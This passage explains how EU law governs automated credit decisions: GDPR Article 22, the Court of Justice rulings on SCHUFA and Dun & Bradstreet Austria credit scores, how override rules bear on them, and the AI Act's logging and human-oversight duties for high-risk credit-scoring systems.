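In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Processing counts as automated whether the computer uses a statistical model or a human-written rule, such as a knockout rule that refuses everyone above a 40% debt ratio.

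A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, applicants must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement means a decision is no longer solely automated only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. An analyst who really decides a referred application meets that standard, but a clerk who can only read out the refusal doesn't.

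Banks often buy credit scores from outside agencies, so it can be unclear who made the lending decision. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the person their score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders that bought its scores made the decisions.

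The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's choice counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

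Override rules affect how strongly a bank draws on a score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores. If the bank's rules and analysts approve five of them anyway, the score still determines nearly every outcome. If they approve 400, the agency has a much better argument that it only supplied information. The Court didn't set a percentage. In either case, Article 22 still covers any refusal that the bank's own computer issues without human involvement.

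A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what the applicant can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

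Written rules make this kind of explanation easier. The applicant on parental leave pays $1,200 a month towards debts and receives $2,600, so the bank could explain that an income of $3,000 would have met the 40% limit. But the explanation would mislead them if the model would still have refused the application at $3,000. To give a useful answer, the bank has to rerun the model and all the rules with the new income.

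### Logging and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

According to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules defined by people is not AI. A lender that decides entirely by a written table is therefore outside the Act, while one that uses a machine-learning model to score applicants is covered. The Act doesn't say how to treat written rules added on top of such a model. If a supplier sells the model and the rules as one product, it makes sense to treat them as one system. The answer is less clear when a bank buys a score and adds its own rules.

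The Act's credit-scoring category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. This could matter to the applicant on parental leave, because an unresolved fraud flag turns their referral into a refusal. The fraud software that determined the outcome might not be high-risk under the Act, even though the model that estimates their risk would be.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor the system. Suppliers and users generally have to keep these logs for at least six months, and banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The Act doesn't specifically mention override rules, but a log that left out which rules fired would be little help in tracing a problem.

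Suppliers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A bank that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require someone to approve every loan, but an override rule can't replace the overseer, because the overseer must be a person. The front-desk employees in HIIG's study of German banks couldn't do this job when the traffic light was red, but a risk analyst could if the application reached one.
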